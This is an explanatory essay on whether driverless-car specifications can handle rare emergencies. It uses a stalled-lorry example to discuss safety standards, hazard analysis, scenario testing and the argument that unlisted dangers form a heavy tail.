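# Whether driverless cars are adequately specified for rare emergencies

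## What it means to specify a car for an emergency

In a driverless car, an automated system of hardware and software does all the driving, and no human has to be ready to take over immediately. The car's builders must decide in advance what it should do on the road. Its specification is everything that determines this, including written requirements, rules in code, and the data and scoring from which its software learns. Most of a specification concerns ordinary traffic. Engineers, roboticists and companies disagree about whether it can also be adequate for rare emergencies, including ones its authors never anticipated.

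### A lorry past a blind bend

In an invented case, a lorry has stalled just past a blind bend on a wet two-lane mountain road. The road has a solid centre line, a rock face on one side and a drop on the other. A driverless car comes round the bend with about 60 m of road in view. Its tyres allow braking at up to 3 m/s², less than half the rate possible on a dry road. Thirty vehicles an hour come from each direction.

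Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. The car needs about 32 m to stop from 50 km/h and the whole 60 m from about 68 km/h. These figures exclude the distance it travels between detecting the lorry and braking. At thirty vehicles an hour, if the car stops behind the lorry for ten minutes, about five vehicles will come round the bend behind it, each with the same short view.

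The case has three variants. In the first, the lorry blocks one lane and leaves the other open. In the second, it has swung sideways across the road and blocks both. In the third, the driverless car itself has broken down in the lorry's place.

With one lane open, the car has five options.

| Option | What the car has to know |
|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | Why the lorry has stopped and whether it will move; whether traffic from behind can see the car in time |
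| Creep forward to see | How far forward a view past the lorry opens up; how much of the car will stand in the other lane by then |
| Cross the line and pass | Whether the law allows it; whether the other lane will stay clear for the whole manoeuvre; how long the lorry is, and whether anyone is on foot around it |
| Reverse | What is coming round the bend behind; where the nearest wider stretch of road lies |
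| Turn round | The width of the road and the exact edge of the drop; how long the car will lie across both lanes; whether another route exists |

Even waiting behind a stopped vehicle can require knowing why it stopped. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the vehicles that block the narrow one-way streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A refuse lorry will stop again every few yards, so he takes the first side street. A delivery van probably won't stop again soon, so it is better to stay behind it. A driver reading a text message needs a gentle touch of the horn, but someone helping a frail passenger out of a car at a home for the elderly needs time. A system that registers only a stationary vehicle in its lane has no basis for treating these cases differently.

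Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, reprinted in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, forbids drivers to cross double white lines when the nearer one is solid. It makes an exception for passing a stationary vehicle if necessary, "provided the road is clear". The Code's chapter *Using the road (159 to 203)* repeats the ban for overtaking, refers to the same exception, and advises drivers not to overtake if in doubt. The exception would cover passing the stalled lorry, but the driverless car cannot confirm that the road is clear. An oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h covers 60 m in a little over four seconds, and pulling round a lorry from a standstill on a wet road usually takes longer.

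Brad Templeton, a consultant on driverless cars, defended reversing in Robohub's *Meeting on a narrow road* (2015). He argued that when two cars meet on a road too narrow for both, a car with a good map has the position of every passing place and can back up to the nearest one more accurately than a person could. Such a map would help on the mountain road too, but it would not show a vehicle about to round the bend from behind unless that vehicle was also reporting its position.

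In the second variant the car cannot pass, and it could be waiting for hours. In the third it may have no manoeuvre left, and its remaining task is to warn other road users. US regulations have long covered this situation for human drivers. If a commercial vehicle stopped within 500 feet (about 150 m) of a curve, the crest of a hill or another obstruction to view (US Code of Federal Regulations, 2008), the driver had to place a warning signal 100 to 500 feet from the vehicle, towards the obstruction (Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, 2010). Following this rule requires someone who can get out and carry the signal there.

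### From sensors to a manoeuvre

Driving software repeats a loop many times a second. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the engineering body SAE International, divides driving into subtasks. The system detects, recognises and classifies objects and events, plans a manoeuvre, and carries it out by steering, accelerating and braking. It also has to make the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals.

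Sensing comes first. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that turns their signals into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and class, such as "lorry" or "pedestrian". How early an object enters the list matters a great deal. Aurora's *Recognizing and avoiding a stopped vehicle*, a showcase page from a company that builds driverless lorries, presents a simulation in which the system detects a stalled vehicle from over 150 m away at highway speed. Traffic fills the next lane, so the simulated lorry slows, waits for the lane to clear and then goes round. This resembles the first variant of the mountain road, but without the bend. There, the rock face limits the view to 60 m, and a better sensor in the same position would not extend it.

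The system then predicts what each object will do over the next few seconds. It has to infer from clues, such as hazard lights or a driver standing beside the cab, that the lorry will stay where it is. It makes these predictions only for objects that the sensors have found, so the developers must decide in advance whether it should also allow for a car still hidden by the bend.

The planner comes last and chooses the car's path and speed. In a common design, it generates candidate paths, compares them and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. Some developers instead train one large model to handle most or all of the steps from sensor data to driving. This approach, known as end-to-end learning, makes sensing, predicting and planning less distinct from one another.

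A specification enters this loop in several places, most visibly as a written requirement. In *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) define a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements for the manoeuvres an automated vehicle may perform under specified conditions. They separate broad expectations from law, society and ethics, such as "respect the right of way", from the behaviour developers choose for a particular scenario. Getting from one to the other always takes assumptions and trade-offs. At a pedestrian crossing, for instance, developers might reasonably assume that an adult crossing outside the marked area will wait for the car, while a child might walk out believing that the car must stop. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without any part having broken,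 requires developers to look for gaps in their specifications but, as Salem and colleagues point out, gives no method for specifying the behaviour in the first place.

A second way to specify a car's behaviour is to write rules in code. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) gave a planner a short list of formal rules: keep off the pavement, do not cross a solid centre line, travel in the correct direction, and do not cross a dotted line. The researchers regarded the dotted-line and direction rules as ones that a car may quite naturally break, and the solid-line rule as one that it should keep. Translating traffic law into code forces choices that the law leaves open. To encode "provided the road is clear", a programmer has to decide how many metres or seconds of empty road count as clear. Salem and colleagues object that such assumptions then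 become part of the formula, where a later reader cannot trace them.

Scoring is less familiar to outsiders, but it often decides the outcome. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance and a larger number means a worse violation. A crude speed-limit rule would score 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, so a car that had to exceed the limit would get the same score however long it did so. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit. Developers then rank the rules. If the ranking places every rule above or below every other, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves down to the next only if the paths tie.

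One of their simplified examples has an obstacle in the road and four rules, which concern being blocked, leaving the lane, coming too close to the obstacle, and the length of the path. Being blocked ranks as the worst violation. The car squeezes past inside its lane if leaving the lane ranks second, and crosses the lane boundary if coming too close ranks second. On the mountain road the lorry fills the lane, so the car must either stay blocked or cross the line, and under both rankings it crosses. If lane keeping ranked above blockage, the car would wait until the lorry moved. In each case the planner is working correctly, because it does what the ranking requires. A rule against collisions would rank above these four, but the planner can score a path on that rule only from the traffic it has detected or been told to assume.

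Training data also specifies how a car behaves, though nobody writes the behaviour down. Engineers choose recordings of driving, often label what the sensors picked up, and adjust the software until its output fits the data. If they record only on dry days, that affects how the car behaves on a wet bend, just as a written requirement would.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

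How much a specification must cover depends on who handles the situations that the system cannot. SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while a human driver constantly supervises. A Level 3 system does all the driving but may ask a person to take over, after which it has to keep driving for only several seconds. From Level 4 upwards the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself when it cannot continue. SAE International uses "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, but only Levels 4 and 5 are driverless, because a Level 3 car still needs somebody ready to drive. These terms may change, since the international counterpart of SAE's document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021),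 has the status "to be revised".

A Level 4 system is designed to drive only within its operational design domain, a specified set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, whereas a Level 5 system has no such limits. A Level 4 domain can be very narrow. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a lorry that carries parts by day along one set route from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

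A narrow domain is a reasonable way to handle many hard cases. Templeton argues in a Robohub article that developers have usually already thought of the awkward situations that convince newcomers the technology is far off, and that they will keep their cars off any road where they have not solved them. An operator who excludes wet mountain roads never has to deal with the lorry stalled on one. But a domain is a set of conditions fixed in advance, so it cannot exclude events such as a lorry breaking down on a road it allows. Conditions can also change during a trip. SAE International describes a motorway system that needs visible lane lines, copes with a short stretch where they have faded, and hands over to a person when a longer stretch follows.

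### What counts as an edge case

People in the industry call a situation like the mountain road an edge case, and they often mean that it is rare. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, thinks this meaning is misleading. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as something under-represented in the training data or missing from it, whether or not people find it unusual. His team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it on scenes with rain or construction sites, where such clothing is common.

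Koopman pictures training data as clusters of points, one for dry days and another for wet ones. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the system has no basis for a response. A road that is damp after rain lies between them, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. The second problem is easier to overlook because a damp road looks ordinary to a person.

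New combinations of ordinary things are harder still. Suppose the training data contains plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person rests a hand on a stop sign fixed in the pavement, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two scenes contain nearly the same objects, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed to the ground.

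The mountain road is one of these combinations. A lorry, a bend, rain and a solid line are each common, but whether the four together form an edge case depends on each developer's data.

Koopman goes further and says that any mistake without an equipment defect shows, by definition, that the car has met an edge case. He concedes that some people would object, and they would have reason to. If every mistake proves a gap in training, the definition can't help explain why a mistake happened. It also fits badly where engineers wrote the behaviour by hand. It is more useful to define an edge case more broadly, as a situation that the design or the training data covers poorly or not at all, whether or not people find it unusual.

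### What "unprepared" can mean

If a driverless car does the wrong thing behind the stalled lorry, commentators will call it unprepared, a word that covers three different failures.

The developers may never have written the requirement. They may have covered passing a stopped vehicle and waiting behind one without asking what the car should do when the road will stay shut all night. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), which compared driver-assistance features with British road rules, describes what looks like a similar gap. A BMW's lane-change feature did not treat double centre lines differently, and on a four-lane country road it would have changed lanes across a double solid one. A human driver was still in charge, so the gap mattered less than it would in a driverless car.

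A requirement can also exist but conflict with another. Brooks writes in his essay that he once drove to the end of his one-way street and found the only permitted turning closed for construction. His only legal choice was to stop where he was. He drove the wrong way down a one-way street instead, and he asks whether empty cars should do the same or pile up at the junction. On the mountain road, "do not cross the solid line" similarly conflicts with "do not block the road". A ranking of rules can settle such a conflict automatically. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks the rule against crossing a solid line above the rule against crossing a dashed one. When a stationary vehicle comes into view too late for the car to stop, the planner breaks the dashed-line rule and steers round it. A ranking produces an answer even for conflicts that nobody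 considered when writing it, but that answer may not be a good one.

In the remaining case the requirement is sound but the system fails to meet it. *Integrated Behavior Planning and Motion Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports failures from 90 simulated trials of a planner designed to obey traffic rules. In one, the car overtook aggressively and hit the vehicle on its left, possibly because its prediction of other vehicles' paths was naive. In another, it swerved away from a neighbouring vehicle and onto a solid yellow line. The researchers think this probably happened because the crossroads had no explicit lane markings, so the scoring penalty for crossing them was not in effect. Adding more requirements would not have prevented either failure.

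The three problems can look identical to a witness, who sees only a car on the wrong side of a line, but they need different fixes. Poor performance needs better engineering, and a missing requirement needs someone to imagine the situation. A conflict needs someone with the authority to decide which rule takes priority, because more training data can't settle whether a car may break the law to clear a road.

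There are five competing views on how far these failures can be prevented in rare emergencies. The first is that developers can list dangerous situations systematically and test the car against them before release. Sceptics reply that no list can be long enough, because rare events form a heavy tail, in which a great many kinds of event are each unlikely but together carry much of the risk. A third group would replace most of the list with a few general driving rules, such as never driving too fast to stop within the visible stretch of road. A fourth trusts software to learn judgement from large amounts of driving and apply it to scenes that nobody recorded. The fifth, more modest view is that the car need not solve the emergency if it can reach a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state) and ask a human what to do.

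## The case for listing dangerous situations and testing them in advance

Safety engineers who want to list dangerous situations in advance promise a disciplined search rather than a complete list. They look for dangers from several directions, decide what the car should do about each, test that it does so, and estimate the risk that remains. Developers don't need to have pictured a lorry on a particular mountain bend, as long as they have asked what happens when something stands still just out of view and have tested enough versions of that situation to learn at what speed the car hits it. The search also leaves a written record, so after a crash an investigator can check whether anyone had considered the situation.

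### Why looking for broken parts was not enough

Carmakers already had a standard for the safety of electronics, ISO 26262. It covers malfunctions, which happen when hardware fails at random or when a systematic fault, such as a software bug, makes a system depart from its design. Engineers using it list the hazards for the whole vehicle, assess the risk of each and set safety goals, assuming throughout that the design itself is safe.

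The stalled lorry shows where that assumption fails. A car with sound brakes, working sensors and bug-free software could enter the bend at 80 km/h, detect the lorry at 60 m and hit it, because it needs 82 m to stop on the wet road. If nobody specified a lower speed for blind bends, the car would have done what its design required, and engineers looking only for broken parts would find nothing wrong.

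ISO (2022) addressed this gap in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The standard replaced a preliminary version from 2019, extended it to every level of driving automation and added a clause on what developers must do once the cars are in use. It covers two kinds of weakness. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples include a specification that omits an unusual road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor's short range or a lack of computing power.

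Either weakness can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The performance insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. On the mountain road, the missing speed requirement is an insufficiency of specification, and the lorry standing beyond the bend is the triggering condition.

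Some faults belong to both standards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies failures of the sensors that observe the road, places a worn light detector mainly under ISO 26262 and scattering by airborne droplets or dust under ISO 21448. Condensation inside a cracked lens involves both, because it requires a broken part and damp weather.

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the car handles them safely. The lorry scenario is unknown and hazardous until an engineer thinks of it or a simulation turns it up, when it becomes known and hazardous. It becomes known and safe after the developers change the design, or restrict where the car may drive, and the car passes its tests. The fourth area holds scenarios that nobody has considered but that the car would handle safely.

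Developers cannot count the scenarios they don't know about, so under the standard they judge the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum of one accident in a certain number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Reaching a validation target, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, then provides evidence that the car meets the criterion. ISO's examples use letters in place of numbers, and developers have to justify the values they choose.

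### A pedestrian behind parked cars

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) included engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the lorry maker MAN and the chip maker Infineon. In *What's Really Different with AI*, they applied this vocabulary to a hypothetical case. A car drives on straight city streets with one lane each way and vehicles parked along the side, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of the parked vehicles.

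The hazard is injury to a pedestrian. The hazardous behaviour is continuing along the lane too fast to brake in time, and the resulting event is a collision. The underlying weakness, according to Nolte and colleagues, is that the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, because the specification omits hidden areas that may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area.

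They propose that developers include hidden areas in the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to be able to respond to hidden pedestrians as well as visible ones. If the car uses machine learning, the training set must therefore contain labelled hidden areas. The analysis up to that requirement is the same whether engineers wrote the behaviour by hand or trained it.

Nolte and colleagues present the case as an illustration. They took the scenario from earlier work and did not test a car. The case therefore shows how engineers can trace a known danger to a missing requirement, but not how they would discover an unknown one. It does, however, show that list-makers do not need a separate entry for every conceivable accident, contrary to a common caricature. Once "a road user in a hidden area" is on the list, someone can extend that entry from parked cars to rock faces and from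 pedestrians to stalled lorries.

### Where the entries come from

Engineers first analyse the specification for hazards by asking what harm the car could do while behaving as specified. They assess the risk and set acceptance criteria, then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which summarises the activities in ISO 21448, describes a loop in which the results of this search feed back into the list of hazards.

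System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) makes the search more systematic. Nancy Leveson, an American safety researcher, developed it on the view that accidents come from inadequate control of a system as well as from broken components. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes STPA's four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action might come about.

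For the stalled lorry, two of the control actions are braking and crossing the line to pass.

| How the action can be unsafe | Braking | Crossing the line to pass |
|---|---|---|
| It is absent | The car hits the lorry | The car stands behind the lorry while traffic comes round the bend |
| It is present and causes danger | A vehicle close behind runs into the car | An oncoming vehicle is already in the other lane |
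| It comes too early, too late or out of order | From 60 km/h, the car starts braking 20 m late and has 40 m for a stop that takes 46 m | The car pulls out before it can see past the lorry |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes while still rolling towards the lorry | The car halts halfway and blocks the open lane |

Using the table, the analyst has to consider whether waiting could be dangerous, which someone thinking only about collisions with the lorry could easily overlook. In the last step, the analyst might find that the car pulls out too early because its software treats unseen road as empty, and would then turn that finding into a new requirement.

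STPA is harder to apply when there are few separate control actions to examine. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, notes that STPA's steps suit engineered components but must be reinterpreted for a trained neural network. *UniSTPA* (2025) found that earlier applications to driving had mostly covered individual modules of conventional systems and had not fully analysed end-to-end systems.

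Another way to avoid overlooking something is to describe the scene in layers. The German research project PEGASUS produced a widely used model with six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. The third layer prompts an analyst to consider roadworks or a warning triangle, and the sixth prompts them to consider a hazard report sent to the car.

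Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, combined these layers with 21 behaviours that a driverless vehicle should be able to demonstrate: eight for highways, eight for urban roads and five for freight hubs. They work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. Combining each behaviour with the possible settings of the layers produces families of test scenarios, such as a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap.

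This scheme does not cover the stalled lorry. None of its three domains is a rural two-lane road, and none of its behaviours involves passing a stationary vehicle through the oncoming lane. The closest is the highway lane change, which may start only if the signs and road layout permit it. Shinde and colleagues call their taxonomy illustrative and incomplete, so the omission is not a mistake, but it shows that a grid can leave out a whole type of road without any cell looking empty.

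A second standard, ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), describes how to organise the testing. It sets out two complementary starting points, the range of scenarios the car may meet and the system itself, and concentrates on the first. Developers define the relevant range, derive critical scenarios from known risk factors, choose concrete tests, run them and evaluate the results. A critical scenario contains at least one risk factor, while a hazardous scenario is one in which harm will occur unless something other than the driving system prevents it. By these definitions, the blind bend is critical for every car but may be hazardous only for one that enters too fast.

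The annexes of ISO 34502 treat risks from traffic, perception and vehicle control separately. JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0*, from the Japanese carmakers' association, likewise has separate methods for disturbances to perception and to the vehicle. On the mountain road, these categories would lead an engineer to consider the oncoming car, the rock face and the wet tyres. ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways, but a developer could borrow its method for the mountain road.

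### 9.8 million stalled lorries

Engineers turn an entry on the list into a test by making it more exact in three stages. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a lorry has stalled just past a blind bend on a wet road". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range and preferably a distribution showing how common its values are. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and a simulator can run it.

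Here is a modest logical scenario for the lorry, with ten parameters and five values for each.

| Parameter | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Length of road in view | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 m |
| Width of road left open by the lorry | 0, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 m |
| Length of the lorry | 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 m |
| Person on foot | None; behind the lorry; beside the cab; in the open lane; walking towards the car |
| Oncoming vehicles per hour | 0, 15, 30, 60, 120 |
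| Speed of oncoming vehicles | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 km/h |
| Vehicles per hour from behind | 0, 15, 30, 60, 120 |
| Braking that the tyres allow | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 m/s² |
| Light and visibility | Daylight; low sun; dusk; night; fog |
| Speed of the driverless car at the bend | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 km/h |

Five values for each of ten parameters give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, concrete scenarios. If each covers a minute of driving and runs in real time, one simulator would need about 18.6 years to run them all. A thousand simulators in parallel would need a week, so a large company could test them all. But these ten parameters cover only three of the six PEGASUS layers and leave out road markings, warning triangles and digital hazard reports. With fifteen parameters there would be 30.5 billion cases, and the same thousand simulators would need 58 years to test a single lorry on a single type of bend.

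Many of the cases are nearly the same, so engineers look for a smaller set that still covers the important differences. One approach is to require every pair of values from different parameters to occur together in at least one test. The ten parameters have 1,125 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. But whether the car can stop before hitting the lorry depends on the combination of its speed, the grip of its tyres and the length of road in view. Those three parameters have 125 combinations, and each test contains only one, so a few dozen tests must miss most of them. An engineer who understands braking would add the missing combinations by hand or calculate the outcomes, but that requires knowing beforehand which parameters interact.

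Shinde and colleagues cite Amersbach and Winner's finding of a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed for statistical proof and the number computers can run. They describe coverage of combinations as a practical substitute. Developers therefore put much of their effort into finding the cases most worth running.

### Looking for the rare failures

Developers can look for dangerous situations in recordings from cars already on the road. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a tool named Meteor that searches millions of hours of driving data for apparent failures. Meteor generates a hypothesis about the cause of a failure, then looks for similar scenes to test it. In Mobileye's example, the perception model gave too little weight to small, low obstacles that blended into the road. If the similar scenes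 confirm the weakness, Meteor selects some of them for training. A second tool, Genario, produces synthetic versions with different obstacles, road layouts, weather and light.

Mobileye says that Meteor looks for failures that recur, such as failing to detect partly hidden pedestrians. It does not target "black swan" events, which the company regards as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions that nobody can realistically train against. This focus is sensible, but it leaves the strangest emergencies to some other safeguard. Mobileye's account also includes no failure rates from before and after the training, so it doesn't show how well the training works.

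Recordings contain few serious dangers, and staging them on real roads is expensive. *AnchorDrive* (2026) gives this as the reason for generating dangerous scenarios artificially, using a language model and a diffusion model, the type of software behind many image generators. In adversarial search, an older technique, software runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to crashing, changes something, and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash. On the mountain road, it would soon stop testing entry speeds of 30 km/h and concentrate on those near 68 km/h, the highest speed at which the car could stop in time.

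*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) cites methods that search for dangerous scenarios using evolutionary algorithms, gradients or diffusion models. A search that rewards crashes can easily return crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as one where an oncoming car swerves at the last instant. Some of the newer work cited in the paper restricts the search to feasible scenarios or attributes responsibility for the crash.

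Language models can also propose scenarios and revise them based on the results. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) pairs a "student" model with a "teacher" model in a loop that generates tests likely to cause collisions. The researchers compared the pair only with the student model alone. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of dividing the roles from the effect of the models' ability, and they do not claim that the pair would outperform a single, more powerful model.

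Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) report a fuller test in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in the right order while avoiding obstacles in a circular room. The robot used a simple seven-beam lidar and had already trained on 15 million randomly generated tasks.

One language model drafted layouts of tiles and obstacles, a different model criticised them, and the first revised them. A simulator then ran each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, had more than 24 collisions, or visited under three-quarters of the tiles on average, the system generated similar layouts. Otherwise it generated different ones. The researchers produced 512 layouts this way and compared them with two sets of 512 random ones, which made 25,600 runs for each method.

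The robot failed more often and had more collisions on the language models' layouts than on either random set. The worst-scoring layout placed a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, where the robot had 89 collisions in 50 runs. Hodge and colleagues also noticed that the robot could not recognise when it was boxed in, so it either kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle aside. The same flaw would be dangerous in a driverless car behind a lorry that blocked both lanes.

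The comparison is weaker than it appears. The language models usually chose ten obstacles, the maximum, and occasionally exceeded it. Layouts in one random set had one to ten obstacles, and those in the other had five to ten. Some of the extra collisions may therefore have come from crowding alone, and a third random set with ten obstacles in every layout would have helped to test this. The generated layouts also covered less of the room than the random ones. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods together and acknowledge having no absolute measure of coverage. Only the robot moved in their simulation, so the results are weak evidence about traffic.

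### What the search leaves out

All these methods vary parameters that somebody has chosen. The table of ten parameters for the lorry omits the delay between detecting the obstacle and braking. If braking starts a second late, the limit of 68 km/h falls to about 58 km/h. A test at 60 km/h with instant braking would pass, but a real car with a one-second delay would crash. Running all 9.8 million cases would not reveal the mistake. An experienced engineer would be unlikely to forget this delay, but a search also cannot find a lorry shedding its load, or a stranded driver waving the car through, unless someone has included a parameter for it.

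Language models can describe things that nobody put in a table, but the system built by Hodge and colleagues required them to write each layout in a fixed format. Checking software treated any new field as an error. This kept invalid layouts out of the simulator, but it also meant that the models could rearrange tiles and obstacles but not add a new kind of danger. A person could extend the format, and the researchers plan to add moving obstacles, but the simulator would then have to reproduce the new danger realistically.

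Sensors are particularly hard to simulate. A simulator can blur a camera image to represent rain, but simulating a cracked lens with condensation inside requires modeling both the damage and the weather. If the programmers did not model how the two combine, a car may pass every simulated test and still fail when its lens is cracked and the weather is damp.

Even for a known disturbance, one safe limit may not suit every situation. *When and How Severely* (2026) measured how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six scenarios. The single limit derived from all six together was too strict for four of them. The paper also points out that two disturbances can cause the same average error in the car's path even when one produces mostly minor deviations and the other more severe ones. These findings support testing each scenario separately, although doing so requires more tests.

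*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) shows how engineers can acknowledge such gaps. It proposes a statistical check on whether a lidar detection target that holds in one condition also holds in another. The check can show that the detector meets the target, show that it misses the target, or find too few data to decide. If the detector misses the target, the supplier can adjust the detector, or the carmaker can restrict the operational design domain or add protection elsewhere in the system. The third outcome matters most here, because a developer with hardly any recordings of wet mountain bends at dusk would have to write "not determined" and could not count the condition as safe merely because no failure had occurred.

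In reply to these objections, Nolte and colleagues accept that developers cannot foresee every situation and that the uncertainty of an open world never disappears. They argue that testing should therefore continue after release, with developers monitoring the cars in use, reassessing the risk when an assumption turns out to be wrong, and updating the software. In severe cases, developers should be able to ground the whole fleet until they have dealt with the problem. ISO 21448 requires a process of this kind in its clause on operation. ISO 34502 has an annex on constrained random testing, which is meant to find critical scenarios that the analysts missed, and another on checking whether a virtual test platform is fit for use.

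Engineers can also point out that the rival approaches require testing in specific situations too. If a car follows a general rule that it must be able to stop within the stretch of road it can see, developers still have to test it on wet bends to show that it obeys the rule. A system that has learned to drive needs the same tests. Even an incomplete list of situations can be the best available record of what a developer has checked.

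This is a strong argument for making the list, but a weaker one for thinking the list is sufficient. Monitoring works well when a situation recurs, because lessons from the first failure or near miss can protect every other car in the fleet. But it comes too late for the people in the first car to meet an unlisted danger. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often these first encounters happen and how much harm they do, and sceptics estimate both to be higher than the list-makers do.

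## The case that the list can never be long enough

How often driverless cars meet unlisted dangers depends on how many kinds of danger exist and how common each is. If a few hundred kinds cause nearly all the harm, developers can find and fix them one by one. Sceptics believe much of the harm comes from a heavy tail of rare kinds, so numerous that testing will miss most of them.

### Koopman's argument

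Koopman made this case in a position paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, and posted its abstract on his blog as *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He returned to it in his 2026 essay on edge cases. The argument has five premises.

1. On open roads, a driverless car meets surprises, which are dangerous situations that its design does not handle.
2. There are a great many kinds of surprise, and most kinds are very rare.
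3. Together, the rare kinds cause more harm than the public should accept.
4. A developer who drives, waits for failures and fixes them will find the common kinds quickly but miss most of the rare ones.
5. Each fix removes only the kind of surprise that prompted it.

If all five hold, the risk stops falling while it is still too high, no matter how long the developer continues. This limit is the "ceiling" in the paper's title.

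Koopman supports the second premise mostly with examples, such as residents who reserve parking spaces with chairs, students who run from their buses across a busy road just before classes start, and streets closed for foot races. Most of these are local combinations of ordinary things, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly, as with the 9.8 million versions of the stalled lorry.

He illustrates the fourth premise with a lottery. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets to learn the payouts might see one $50,000 prize but would almost certainly miss the most important outcome, the jackpot, which has odds of 1 in 292,201,338. Severe crashes are also rare per mile, so a large set of driving data can contain very few of them.

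The third premise is a judgement about acceptable risk. Koopman says developers don't need to catch every edge case, only enough that people will accept the rest. He thinks that point is "easily a decade away", if developers can reach it at all.

Koopman's confidence has grown. In the 2018 abstract he wrote only that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Later that year, in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". His 2026 essay says that edge cases are infinite for practical purposes, but it contains no measurement to support the change. He does treat the companies' use of remote assistants as an admission of defeat, but a company might also need assistants for common problems that its software handles badly.

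### Other sceptics, and what has happened since

In his 2017 essay, Brooks expected further puzzles in "the thousands, perhaps millions, of unique neighborhoods around the world". He predicted that Level 4 or 5 cars would not be on the streets for a very long time, especially with nobody inside.

Brooks's timing was too pessimistic. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, launched its service in 2020 (AutoTrader, *Edge Cases Are the Final Frontier for Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2025) and had nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas by July 2026 (Entrepreneur, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). He was better at predicting the difficulties. He doubted that software could follow a police officer's hand signals at a blocked junction, and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a recall partly over junctions where people direct traffic.

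A larger fleet also encounters more kinds of rare events. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Squair (2018) took up Koopman's argument and warned that very rare events would become visible once companies put many more vehicles on the road. Waymo's fleet has since quintupled, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars encountering situations for which they have "no script".

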